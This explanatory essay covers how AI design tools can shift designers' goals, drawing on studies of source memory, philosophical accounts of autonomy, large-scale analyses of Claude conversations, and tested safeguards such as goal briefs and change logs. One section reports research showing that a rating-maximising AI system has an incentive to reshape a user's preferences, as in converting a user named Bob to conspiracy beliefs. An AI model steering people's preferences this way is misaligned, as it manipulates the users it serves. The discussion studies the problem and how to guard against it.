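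The form of the question probably also affects how much credit people claim. Bergh and colleagues gave their students a seven-point scale, from sole authorship by the student to sole authorship by the tool, with several kinds of shared credit in between. Only 2 of the 29 students who had ChatGPT claimed sole authorship. They were answering a researcher, had nothing to lose, and didn't have to choose between all the credit and none. *Who wrote it?*, by Draxler and colleagues from LMU Munich, calls for simple, intuitive ways to declare each party's contribution.

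All these people knew that they had used AI. A designer can also make a false claim honestly, because she has forgotten.

### An experiment on source memory

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember whether an idea was their own. They gave 184 adults in Britain and the United States eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans. Each person entered five ideas per problem, a few words each, and later entered a sentence developing each idea. Participants had to paste in a chatbot's words for half the ideas and half the sentences, and had no access to the chatbot for the rest.

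About a week later, nearly everyone returned and took a memory test, which few of them had guessed was coming. They saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
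|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at remembering who had an idea when the AI had supplied it and they had developed it themselves. They mistook about 60% of those ideas for their own. When people had the idea but the AI wrote the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea 36% of the time.

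Zindulka and colleagues mostly report these effects as changes in odds, which are easy to misread. The odds of being right are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and so *p* = odds / (1 + odds).

The probability that people named an idea's source correctly was 92% when they did everything themselves and 38% when the AI had the idea and they developed it, a drop of a little less than three fifths. The odds fell by 95%, from about 12.2 (0.924 / 0.076) to about 0.61 (0.377 / 0.623). The drop in odds is larger because odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong.

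When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the paper puts the odds of being right 86% lower. The rounded probabilities give odds of about 1.8 (0.640 / 0.360), which is 85% lower than 12.2. The probability of being right fell by less than a third, from 92% to 64%. When people start out almost always right, a drop in odds sounds much larger than the matching drop in probability.

### Why people claimed the AI's ideas

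According to the standard theory, source monitoring, people usually infer where a memory came from using its contents, such as sights, feelings and traces of their own mental effort, rather than retrieving a stored label. When a person develops an AI's idea, her memory of it contains many traces of her own effort, so she can easily mistake the idea for her own.

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a model that separates remembering from guessing. According to the model, people remembered the source of an idea in 39% of the cases where they recognised the sentence. When they didn't remember, they guessed that the idea was their own 57% of the time. This bias is too small to explain the worst result, in which people were right about only 38% of the AI's ideas. Someone with no memory of the source who guessed this way would still be right about 43% of them.

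People probably judged whose idea it was by who had written the sentence. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, so anyone who recognised her own writing could conclude that the idea was hers too. This would also explain why people credited the AI with their own ideas when it had written the sentence. Designers are in a similar position when they look back at a finished drawing, because it shows how someone developed an idea but not who first had it.

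Some of the errors may not have been real mistakes, because the researchers counted an idea as the AI's whenever the person had used the chatbot for it. A participant who typed in her own idea and pasted back the chatbot's wording would have been partly right to claim it later. The task was also unusually confusing, with 40 short ideas, constant switching between working alone and with AI, and little reason to care about any of the ideas. A designer, by contrast, may spend weeks on one idea and have the chat history to check.

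People who developed the AI's ideas rated their confidence about where an idea came from at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Evidence from design tools

Zindulka and colleagues provide good evidence that people mistake a system's short written ideas for their own. They leave design to future research, and there is much less evidence from design tools.

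*VRCopilot* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed-initiative system for arranging rooms in virtual reality. One study compared manual creation, automatic creation by the AI and a "scaffolded" method in between. Participants felt the most agency with manual creation and the least with automatic creation. One participant thought a ready-made layout made people less creative: "it's like the bed's here, I might just keep it there".

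This participant knew who had put the bed there. The comment is evidence that people keep an arrangement because it is already in front of them, but it doesn't show anyone mistaking the arrangement for their own idea. The agency results don't show this either, since someone can feel little agency and still remember what the software did. Zhang and colleagues' study therefore supports the claim that people keep the software's suggestions, but it doesn't establish whether they forget where those suggestions came from.

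A design lead in Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues' study said they couldn't tell their own values from ChatGPT's. That comes closer, but it is one person's remark during a session. Source monitoring theory suggests that the risk of misremembering who had an idea depends on what the software supplies. A designer may remember seeing a generated image's colours and details on the screen, but a goal such as "light enough to carry" has no appearance, so she has fewer cues to help her remember where it came from.

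### How forgetting the source hides a goal shift

After her software showed her a very light frame, the bicycle designer decided that people should be able to carry the bicycle upstairs in one hand. Suppose she then writes this goal into the brief, sets a weight limit and persuades a colleague. She has done nearly all the work on the goal, and the software contributed only briefly at the start. This is close to the combination that people remembered worst in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment. Her case may be even harder to remember correctly, because the software showed her a frame but never stated the goal.

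If ten of the requirements in her brief started this way, and she forgot their sources as often as the experiment's participants did, she would mistake about six of them for her own ideas. The rate for real briefs could easily be higher or lower.

A designer must remember both her earlier goal and what prompted the change to recognize that her goal has shifted and that the software played a part. If she has forgotten only what prompted the change, she will know she changed her mind but think she did so unaided. If she has forgotten only her earlier goal, she may remember the design as a good example of what she had wanted all along. If she has forgotten both, she won't notice any change. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing assistants affected what people said they had believed beforehand, which suggests that memory of earlier views is also unreliable.

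Working on an AI's suggestion can increase a designer's sense of ownership but also make it harder to remember whose idea it was. Wei and colleagues' respondents kept their sense of ownership when they led the work, iterated or rewrote, and longer prompts also seem to help in AI-assisted writing. But people were most likely to forget whose idea it was when they had developed an AI's idea in their own words. Chi and colleagues' participants, who only copied out the AI's goals, felt little ownership of them and knew that they hadn't written them. A designer would probably find it easier to recognise and reject a goal that software gives her directly than one she has developed herself from a picture of a bicycle frame.

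## When a changed goal is still the designer's own

Suppose the bicycle designer had started by writing down a definite goal, that an owner should be able to repair the frame with ordinary tools. Her software then shows her dozens of light, elegant frames with glued joints. By the end of the week she has dropped repairability and wants the lightest frame that folds. She knows that nobody can take a glued joint apart, so she hasn't misunderstood the frames. But it isn't obvious whether the new goal is hers.

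### Three views of the dropped goal

Many design researchers would welcome the change. They think good designers find out what they want by making things, as Quist did on his tracing paper, and some developers of level editors count a reframed task as a success. On this view, "repairable" was the designer's best guess before she had seen any frames, and she learned from seeing them that she had underrated weight. This explains why designers should be free to change their goals, but not how to tell whether she realised how much easier a light bicycle is to carry or just came to prefer light bicycles after looking at a lot of them.

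Others would say that a goal she picked up without noticing or reflecting isn't fully her own, even if it is a good one. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, take a similar view of values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI system pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first. They have the facts right, but the value judgment isn't authentically theirs. The bicycle designer's case is similar if she never considered whether easy repair mattered more to her than low weight. But this standard is demanding, because few designers have reflected on most of what they like.

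A third view is that there was often no earlier goal to protect. Kanwal and Tran cite the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", and they link this to evidence that people construct preferences while choosing. The designer wrote "repairable" but had never decided how much extra weight a repairable joint was worth. On this view, we can judge only the process, such as whether she saw a fair range of frames. The view fits loose goals better than firm ones. If she had promised a client that any village workshop could mend the bicycle, she already had a definite goal to protect.

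### Endorsement, history and unfinished plans

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved to act by that desire. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving did not move them to act. Frankfurt says that such a person takes the drug against their own will.

By this standard, lightness is the designer's own goal if she wants it to guide her work, but not if she keeps choosing light frames while wishing that sleek outlines influenced her less. But the software could have influenced this judgment too. A week of elegant frames might change her idea of what sort of designer to be, and she would then endorse her new taste wholeheartedly. Frankfurt accepted this, and held that it doesn't matter what caused a person to identify with a desire.

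John Christman disagreed, arguing in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that autonomy depends on how a desire formed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself.

To apply Christman's condition, we could show the designer a record of her week and point out that she never saw bolted frames because the program had sorted frames by mass. Her new goal is suspect if she would have objected at the time, had she known. If she wouldn't have minded, the goal is her own even though she didn't notice the sorting. The condition is therefore easier to meet than a rule that she must have noticed the influence.

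It can also be too strict. A designer whose first boss bullied her into caring about repairs may still resent the bullying, but after she has spent twenty years mending bicycles, the goal seems to be her own.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps with the different question of how much the designer had decided beforehand. Bratman points out that plans are usually partial. People settle on an end and fill in many of the details later. Meanwhile, the settled part rules out options that conflict with it.

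If the designer had settled only on a bicycle that was "easy to live with", choosing lightness filled in a detail of that goal. But her goal of making it "repairable with ordinary tools" should have ruled out glued joints before she compared their looks. Dropping that goal would have meant reconsidering her plan, and Bratman thinks people should usually have some reason to do that. If she can recall deciding that few owners repair their own frames, she revised her goal. Otherwise, the goal just stopped affecting her choices, and she has good reason to go back and consider it.

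### Which preference should the software serve?

Software designed to give a designer what she wants can succeed by finding a better frame or by changing what she wants. Suppose she initially weights repairability at 0.7 and lightness at 0.3, but after a week of light frames she weights them at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Frame | Lightness (0–10) | Repairability (0–10) | Score by her earlier weights | Score by her later weights |
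|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolted | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Glued | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 7.6 |

She would have kept her earlier weights and chosen the bolted frame if the gallery had been varied. With the light gallery, she changes her weights and chooses the glued frame. The glued frame is 3.4 points worse than the bolted one under her earlier weights and 2.6 points better under her later ones. Both calculations are correct, and we can't determine from the table which to use.

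The choice affects how the software behaves. She ends the week with a score of 7.6 after the light gallery, and would have ended it with 7.5 after the varied one. If her satisfaction ratings matched these scores, a system trained to maximise her final rating would learn to show her light frames.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function, which scores each outcome, can change over time and in response to the AI system. In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first, Bob wants never to see them, even if he comes to believe them. If he does come to believe them, he then wants always to see them, even if he later stops believing, so no policy is best by both his original and his changed reward function.

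The first exposure loses 100 points by the original Bob's standards, and each later one gains 100 by the standards of the believer he has become. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in therefore has an incentive to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shorter planning removes this incentive but can create others, since clickbait scores well immediately and its harm comes later.

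Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards a system could use and find a weakness in each. Five of them bear most directly on the designer:

| Preference the system serves | What this means for the designer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial one | Keep serving repairability | It can lock in a goal she has good reason to change |
| Whichever she has at each moment | Serve repairability, then lightness | It can reward changing her early on |
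| Her final one | Serve lightness | It ignores her earlier objections |
| The one she would have developed without AI | Serve what she would have come to want on paper | It gives up on AI helping her form better goals |
| All the ones she could come to have | Act only if none of them would rate the result worse than no AI | It often permits nothing |

They suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles serving the final preference.

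The strictest standard can still be met. Suppose the designer would have chosen the bolted frame without AI, and the software finds a frame that scores 6 for lightness and 9 for repairability. This frame scores 8.1 by her earlier weights and 6.6 by her later ones, so unlike the glued frame, it beats the bolted frame by both sets of weights.

Carroll and colleagues also show that the same mathematics can fit a different story, in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose a designer cared only about looks, and software led them to care about repairs. The scores could follow the same pattern, and many people would call the change education. So we can't identify illegitimate influence from the scores alone.

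They define a system's influence by comparing how a person's preferences change with it to how they would have changed without it. This suits design, where goals also change when people work on paper, but nobody can observe what the same designer would have wanted after a week without the software.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, and they propose governing that influence. A system would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

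- It should not set the person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- The person should endorse the outcome when they look back on it.
- The system should move the person's preferences only so far from a baseline.
- It should not add to the factual errors behind those preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence works like a budget. At each step, someone measures the distance between the average preference with the system and the average without it, and the total must stay below a limit *B*:

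Σ distance(average with system, average without system) ≤ *B*.

In the earlier made-up model, five rounds of light frames lowered a designer's weight on repairability from 0.5 to about 0.23. If the weight would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, its distances from 0.5 over the five rounds are about 0.08, 0.14, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27, which total about 0.92. A limit of 0.5 on that total would stop the software in the fourth round.

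Because the measure uses averages, it can miss changes in individual designers. In the version of that model with one light and one repairable frame on each screen, designers moved in opposite directions and their average barely changed, so the measured distance would be almost zero. Software could therefore push every designer to one extreme or the other and still stay within its budget.

Requiring later endorsement also leaves a gap, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences a person ends up with, so Bob the believer would approve of his own conversion. The limit on influence is meant to catch such cases, but someone has to choose the limit and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting and might be a human tutor for a teaching system. Quist would be a natural baseline for software that proposes designs. Kanwal and Tran have only sketched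 their proposal, without testing it in an experiment, and they leave the choice of measures open.

### Four practical tests

These arguments suggest some questions to ask about the designer's new goal, though each can give the wrong answer.

**Would other options have led to another goal?** If a gallery of bolted frames would have left her committed to repairs, the software's selection affected her goal. But what people learn always depends on what they see. Petra would probably not have built her school around a gallery if Quist had drawn something else, yet few people would say he took her goal away. The test can also miss an influence. If every program on the market mostly suggested light frames, switching programs would not change her goal, even if the suggestions had shaped it.

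**Does the designer know where the goal came from?** A designer who knows that the program sorted frames by mass can allow for that, but knowing about an influence doesn't always weaken it much. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a label made little difference to the persuasive chatbot's success. Forgetting the source doesn't make a goal someone else's, either. Few designers could say who taught them to like exposed bolts, but the preference is still their own.

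**Would she endorse the goal after a delay?** A few days away from the screen should remove the effects of tiredness and novelty, but it won't undo a deeper change. Bob the believer could pass this test indefinitely. If the designer spent those days drawing glued joints, she may also endorse the goal because of the work she has put in. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people persist with failing plans they have already invested in. And if she regrets the goal because the bicycle sold badly, her regret is weak evidence about whose goal it was.

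Whether a designer can still go back doesn't settle whether a changed goal is her own. Saved versions of the bolted design help only if she has a reason to open them. People writing with opinionated assistants could delete anything, and their views still shifted. On the other hand, a designer who orders expensive moulds after weighing everything carefully can't easily go back, but the goal is still her own.

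The delay test is the most informative of the four if the designer gets more to look at. She could see the record of her week, her original note about ordinary tools, and a bolted frame drawn as attractively as the glued one. If she still prefers lightness, there is little reason to call the goal anyone else's. But if the software has changed her standards as thoroughly as Bob's, the test won't reveal it, because she would judge by the new standards.

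### Signatures, seals and copyright

Formal approval shows that a client accepted a particular design, but not necessarily that they changed their goals. In the American Institute of Architects' standard agreement between owner and architect, for example, the owner approves the schematic design before the architect develops it further. If the bicycle designer's client saw only glued frames, signing off on one doesn't show that they gave up on repairs.

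A designer's new goal can be her own without being the goal of the project. If the client asked for a repairable bicycle, the designer had no authority to drop that goal on her own, even if she now sincerely prefers a lighter one.

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans in subjects where they lack competence, or plans prepared outside their direction and control. This requires more than a client's signature does, because it covers how the engineer produced the plans. But an engineer could supervise every run of an optimiser, check every load on the glued frame and sign in good conscience. The signature would show that a competent person took responsibility for the plans, but not who decided that weight mattered more than repairs.

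Copyright has even less to do with goals. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone don't give people enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors. People can still get protection for creative changes they make to the output, or for the way they select and arrange it. But American copyright law protects expression, not ideas. The designer could therefore hold the copyright in a bicycle drawing she made herself, even if she took the bicycle's purpose from software. She could have no copyright in a picture generated from prompts alone, however long she has held the goal it serves.

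Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, distinguish "agency", which is intentionally starting an action and directing it towards a goal, from "control", which is the concrete means of carrying it out. A final signature is a form of control because the person can refuse to sign, but it doesn't show that they directed the work towards their own goal.

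*From Outcomes to Experience*, a paper on AI in creative work, argues that designers may shift from originating ideas to selecting them as AI produces more of the concepts. A designer who mainly selects can still have authority over her goals, just as an editor who selects other people's stories can have very definite aims. But the designer has to be able to change the selection criteria and ask for something the AI hasn't offered.

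### Evidence from millions of conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for signs that people were losing their own judgment. They used AI classifiers to rate how far each conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values.

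Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study reports severe potential for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild potential in about 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about creative arts. People mostly asked for the judgments they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back.

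The researchers found no case in that sample where a distorted value judgment had clearly taken hold. But they could detect one only if the person expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. A designer who had happily dropped repairability would leave no such sign. They also define values as deep principles that apply across situations, so a changed preference about bicycle joints might not count. The low rate for creative arts is therefore reassuring about people handing over their moral judgment, but it is much weaker evidence about goal shift.

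Users' ratings also suggest that approval in the moment is a poor test of whether a changed goal is still the designer's own. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that weren't theirs. The researchers identified many of those cases by expressions of regret, so the lower ratings are partly to be expected. People who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations highly.

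Other large studies have found people mostly in charge. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They classed 72% as led by the human with AI assistance, and 18% as work the AI did with little or no human input. For slide presentations, the share done mostly or entirely by the AI rose to 59%. Users reworked the AI's output far more often than they used it unchanged. About half the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and in work on brand identity this often led to clarification or refinement.

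This is good evidence against the idea that most people passively accept what AI gives them. But most users also began with vague, high-level goals, the kind that suggestions can most easily fill in. If the bicycle designer asked for something "easy to live with", rejected five frames and refined the sixth, a classifier would probably label the work as led by her, whether or not her goal came from the frames.

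Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who sets goals. In about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, including what counted as finished, and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures don't show what users would have decided if Claude had offered different options, or none.

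## Ways to keep goals in human hands, and how well they work

To notice changes in her goals, a designer can write down what she wants before opening the software and compare that note with her goals at the end. Designers can use other safeguards during or after the session. Researchers have tested several of these, mostly for their effect on the quality of the work or on how people feel about it.

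### Before the software makes a proposal

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people each write two short professional documents with an AI assistant. For the first document, about half of them, chosen at random, used a version that responded to their first request with controls for specifying what the document should achieve and how to divide up the task, and only then wrote a draft. Everyone used the ordinary assistant for the second document.

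People who had the extra step wrote better documents. They still did better on the second document, where they also gave the AI clearer goals, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. However, they found the AI less helpful and more mentally demanding.

The study measured the quality of the documents, not whether people kept to the goals they had specified. The AI also wrote the controls, so it influenced which parts of the goal people thought about. If an engineer's controls covered mass and stiffness but not servicing, she could fill them all in and still forget that a mechanic has to service the part. Writing her own list first would avoid this.

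Kewenig and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments on the order of human and AI work. In one, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at the time, but gained the most on a later task without AI. In the other, which involved knowledge work, having enough time and starting without free access to a model preserved people's critical thinking and memory of the material, and their work was better overall.

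Designers who start alone often sketch, which should at least delay the narrowing effect of examples that Perttula and Liikkanen found. Neither their study nor the two on the order of work tracked goals. A sketch is an incomplete record of a goal. A drawing of a plain bracket doesn't show whether the engineer wanted it plain to save money or because she liked it that way, so she would need to write the reason beside it. She could also become fixated on her own sketch, just as she could on an AI's picture.

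### Agents that question the designer

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused the ship's engine bracket task that most of the Fusion users in the 2023 study had failed. The participants were 20 mechanical designers who knew Fusion but had never used its generative design feature. Fifteen of them had help from a voice agent that followed their screen and listened to them think aloud. These 15 were told that the agent was an AI, but a person was typing its messages.

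The agent had three versions. One only asked questions. Another offered a planning sheet and a canvas for sketching forces, made suggestions and answered questions. Experts from Autodesk ran the third as they liked, as long as they didn't tell the designer what to do. Each bracket could earn five points, for strength, correct loads, reasonable mass, clear bolt holes and overall size.

| Support (5 designers each) | Average score | Brackets strong enough | Average working time |
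|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 | 56 minutes |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 | 82 minutes |
| Autodesk expert | 3.4 | 4 | 43 minutes |
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 59 minutes |

One question was about how the bolt clearances would affect assembly and servicing. The designer looked at the preview, said "So this part won't be serviceable", and went back to make room for a tool. The same question could have helped the engineer with the pump.

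Other questions did harm or had no effect. One designer had set up the loads correctly, but changed them for the worse when the agent asked what would happen if they were wrong. Explaining the reasoning behind a mistake made another designer more sure of it. The questioning agent sent about 24 messages per session, of which about six led the designer to consider something new and about 18 had no visible effect.

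The groups are too small to rank the three versions, but the gap between designers with and without support is large. An AI agent might do worse than these human operators, because the researcher who ran two of the versions had already studied the mistakes people make on this task.

The brief also set the goal in advance, so the scores show that support helped designers get a given goal into the software, which protects against intent drift. They don't show whether questions protect against goal shift. Questions can even cause goal shift. For example, an agent that asked about servicing every ten minutes but never about price would probably change what the engineer cared about.

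### Interfaces that demand longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made short prompts tedious to submit. In one version of their story-writing tool, people who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for

60 × (1 − words / 150) seconds.

In one version, a 15-word prompt took 54 seconds to submit. In another, the writer had to move a slider up and down 203 times to submit the same prompt.

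Twenty-nine people tried both versions and an ordinary button. The median prompt was 15 words with the ordinary button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Median ownership of the story, out of 100, was 28, 41 and 48 in the same order. Median effort rose from 4 to 20 with both techniques, and people were more frustrated. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

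In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw AI suggestions for expanding their prompts, such as a question about how the characters' relationship affects the story. With the delay or the slider, the median prompt grew to more than 150 words, but these people didn't feel significantly more ownership than those in the first experiment. Some of the extra words answered the AI's questions, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily express more of what the writer wanted.

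Ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to the length of the prompt. One participant said that moving the slider created a slightly deeper connection "since I sort of had to work for it". But moving the slider didn't affect the story, so people can feel more ownership without having more control. A designer who writes 150 words about a chair before seeing any pictures may well have decided more about what she wants, but the experiments didn't test this.

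### Making intent visible and marking what is settled

*DesignerlyLoop* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with two canvases. On one, the designer arranges notes about goals, constraints and ways to judge the result. Opening a note leads to the other canvas, where a language model lays out its reasoning in steps that the designer can edit, delete or regenerate one at a time.

Twenty professional designers used DesignerlyLoop and a simpler diagramming tool, both running the same model, to work on a problem. They rated DesignerlyLoop easier to use (77.6 versus 69 out of 100). Experts rated the concepts made with it as more useful and better overall, but not clearly more novel. One designer said that without it, new information was distracting and "I forget what I was thinking before". This suggests that visible notes can help designers hold on to a goal. But the tool also increased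 mental load, and one designer thought its branching would get in the way when a decision had to be quick. DesignerlyLoop also drafts the first notes itself, so the designer's canvas of goals contains the model's words from the start.

VideoMaker, built by Jin and colleagues, separates a creator's tentative wishes from settled ones, which almost none of the systems reviewed by Ram and colleagues do. When Jin and colleagues interviewed 12 video creators, 11 described results that drifted or wanted to fix one shot without regenerating the rest. VideoMaker therefore displays the creator's confirmed wishes as short labels called seeds. The AI can propose more seeds, but they remain candidates until the creator accepts them. Creators can also revise confirmed seeds. In the paper's example, a creator changes "mother has died" to "mother has been missing for years" because the original seed restricts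 the story too early.

Thirty people, mostly from universities, made one short video with VideoMaker and one with a basic chat and generation tool. They rated VideoMaker higher for preserving their intent (5.33 versus 3.90 out of 7). Its advantage for negotiating how much initiative the AI took was not statistically significant. The image generator did not always follow wishes marked as settled. Some people found that features they had excluded came back in later shots, and one complained that changing one shot had altered another. Thirteen people also said that the system's many modules and technical terms took some getting used to.

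These are people's own ratings, and the seeds may not fully explain them, because VideoMaker also had a script library and a guide to film language. Twenty-two people also said that the seed panel gave them creative directions they hadn't expected. Confirming a seed shows that the creator accepted a wish, but the wish may have come from the AI.

### Records of who contributed what

Provenance displays are meant to show where each part of a work came from. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a text editor in which AI suggestions are grey until the writer accepts them and then turn black. The writer can see which text came from the AI while deciding whether to accept it, but not when rereading the finished letter.

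In a study of 176 people, writers felt less ownership of texts written with AI than of an email they wrote alone, by about 0.85 to 1 point out of 7. Everyone who had AI help saw the grey text, so the study can't show whether the colour made a difference. When the suggestions imitated the writers' style, their sense of ownership rose by 0.43 points, but the share of AI text also rose by about five percentage points.

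*Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar record for images. Its image editor, Roop, stores the AI's suggestions and the person's responses for each region of a picture and summarises them in a heat map. Of the 20 people who used it, 14 rated their own contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. The record reminded people of exchanges they had forgotten, but this didn't always change whom they credited.

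One reason is that the same history can mean different things. Five rounds of revision might show someone pulling the AI back to an idea they already had, or exploring one that came from the AI. Earlier AI suggestions also influenced edits that people started themselves, and Roop automatically gives those edits its highest score for involvement.

*Design Generative AI for Practitioners* describes DesignTrace, which keeps alternatives and earlier versions so designers can return to them, but gives no test results.

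CoTrace, a method for analysing chat logs, comes closer to recording goals. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) use a language model to break each goal into small, checkable requirements. The method records who created, revised or deleted each requirement, and whether the other party's actions prompted it. In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, AI models did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. They contributed more to the details. In a comparison with autonomous agents, chatbots created 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

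Models also influenced requirements that users wrote themselves. In a small sample of these, the influence came most often (60%) from a draft or other work the model had delivered. The bicycle designer's wish for a frame that people can carry upstairs arose similarly.

After Kim and colleagues showed ten people analyses of their own conversations, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly two points on a five-point scale. That is a large change, but the group was very small. Where the model is known, most conversations used one that is now well out of date. CoTrace also analyzes dialogue, but much of what influences an engineer in CAD is on the screen.

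### A proposal for a shared layer of goals

In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (November 2026), Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues proposed keeping such records permanently, in a form that both people and AI systems could use. The paper reports no experiment.

Each goal would have an entry answering seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answers to "why" and "how" would link goals. For the pump bracket, "leave room for a wrench" would link upwards to "service the pump within 60 minutes", which would link to "keep the pump running". An engineer about to drop the wrench clearance could then see what depended on it.

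The entry would also show how the goal had changed and whether a person had stated it or the system had inferred it. An inferred goal would not automatically count as endorsed by the person. The researchers recommend involving people in writing their own goals, citing Chi and colleagues' experiment with AI-written goals.

Molinaro and colleagues describe several problems with their own idea. A system has to infer goals largely from past documents and actions, but an engineer who has designed ten lightweight brackets may want the next one to be cheap instead. Entries go out of date, and asking people to confirm every change would burden them. Managers could use the records to monitor staff. An accurate record also doesn't guarantee that an AI system will act on it, as VideoMaker's users found when excluded features came back.

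### A brief and a log for the bracket

A team could try the main ideas with a shared document. Suppose the engineer is designing the pump bracket with a mechanic and a project manager. On Monday, before anyone opens Fusion, they write a brief:

- Purpose: hold the pump to the wall.
- Firm limits: the bracket carries twice the expected load and costs no more than $60, and a mechanic can service the pump within 60 minutes.
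- Priority: among brackets that meet the limits, a cheaper one beats a lighter one.
- Tentative: steel.
- Open: the shape.

During the week, they log each change to the brief.

| Day | Change | Who proposed it | Reason | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | A lighter bracket now beats a cheaper one | Engineer, after the program listed masses | A bracket should be light | Engineer |
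| Wednesday | The limit for servicing rises from 60 to 90 minutes | Engineer | The lightest bracket needs it | Engineer |
| Thursday | The bracket must withstand vibration | AI agent, by asking about other loads | The pump shakes when it starts | Engineer and manager |

On Friday, the engineer picks bracket B over bracket C. Both can withstand the vibration. Bracket B weighs 0.8 kg and costs $55, and servicing around it takes 90 minutes. Bracket C weighs 0.9 kg and costs $35, and servicing around it takes 45 minutes.

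The team meets again a week later. Before anyone opens the document, the engineer writes down what she remembers of the original brief and where each change came from. She recalls wanting a light bracket from the beginning. The others then open the brief, which puts price first, and the log, which shows that she changed that priority after seeing a list of masses. Nobody can give a reason to make a wall bracket 100 grams lighter, and the mechanic objects to spending an extra 45 minutes on every service. They restore the original priority and the 60-minute limit, and choose C.

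They keep the vibration requirement, even though it came from software, because the pump does shake. They would also have kept the new priority if there had been a good reason for it, such as a wall that could bear little weight.

The brief and the log revealed a reversed priority that the engineer no longer remembered, and showed that she had relaxed the mechanic's limit without asking the mechanic. The brief would also help with intent drift. If she had picked B without changing the limit, anyone who estimated the servicing time would have seen that B broke the limit.

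The team would miss a change that nobody noticed. After a week of elegant brackets, the engineer might start to find plain ones clumsy and reject them without thinking of this as a new goal, so she wouldn't log it. She might also have left the list of masses out of Tuesday's entry, which would make the new priority look like entirely her own idea. A program that automatically saved what was on her screen would help with that omission.

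The brief itself may be incomplete. Molinaro and colleagues cite research by Bond and others showing that people often leave out objectives they later recognise as important. If nobody wrote down that the bracket must resist rust, comparing the result with the brief wouldn't reveal the omission. The log also omits options the program never displayed, such as a standard bracket from a catalogue. If the whole team had spent the week admiring light brackets, they might all have approved B. A colleague who hadn't seen those brackets would be a better reviewer.

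### What the safeguards cost

A brief and a log help only if people go back to them. In the study by Gmeiner and colleagues, all five designers who received a planning sheet looked at it, but only two returned to it later. The bracket team would probably need to schedule the review, because an engineer who is happy with B has no reason to reopen Monday's brief.

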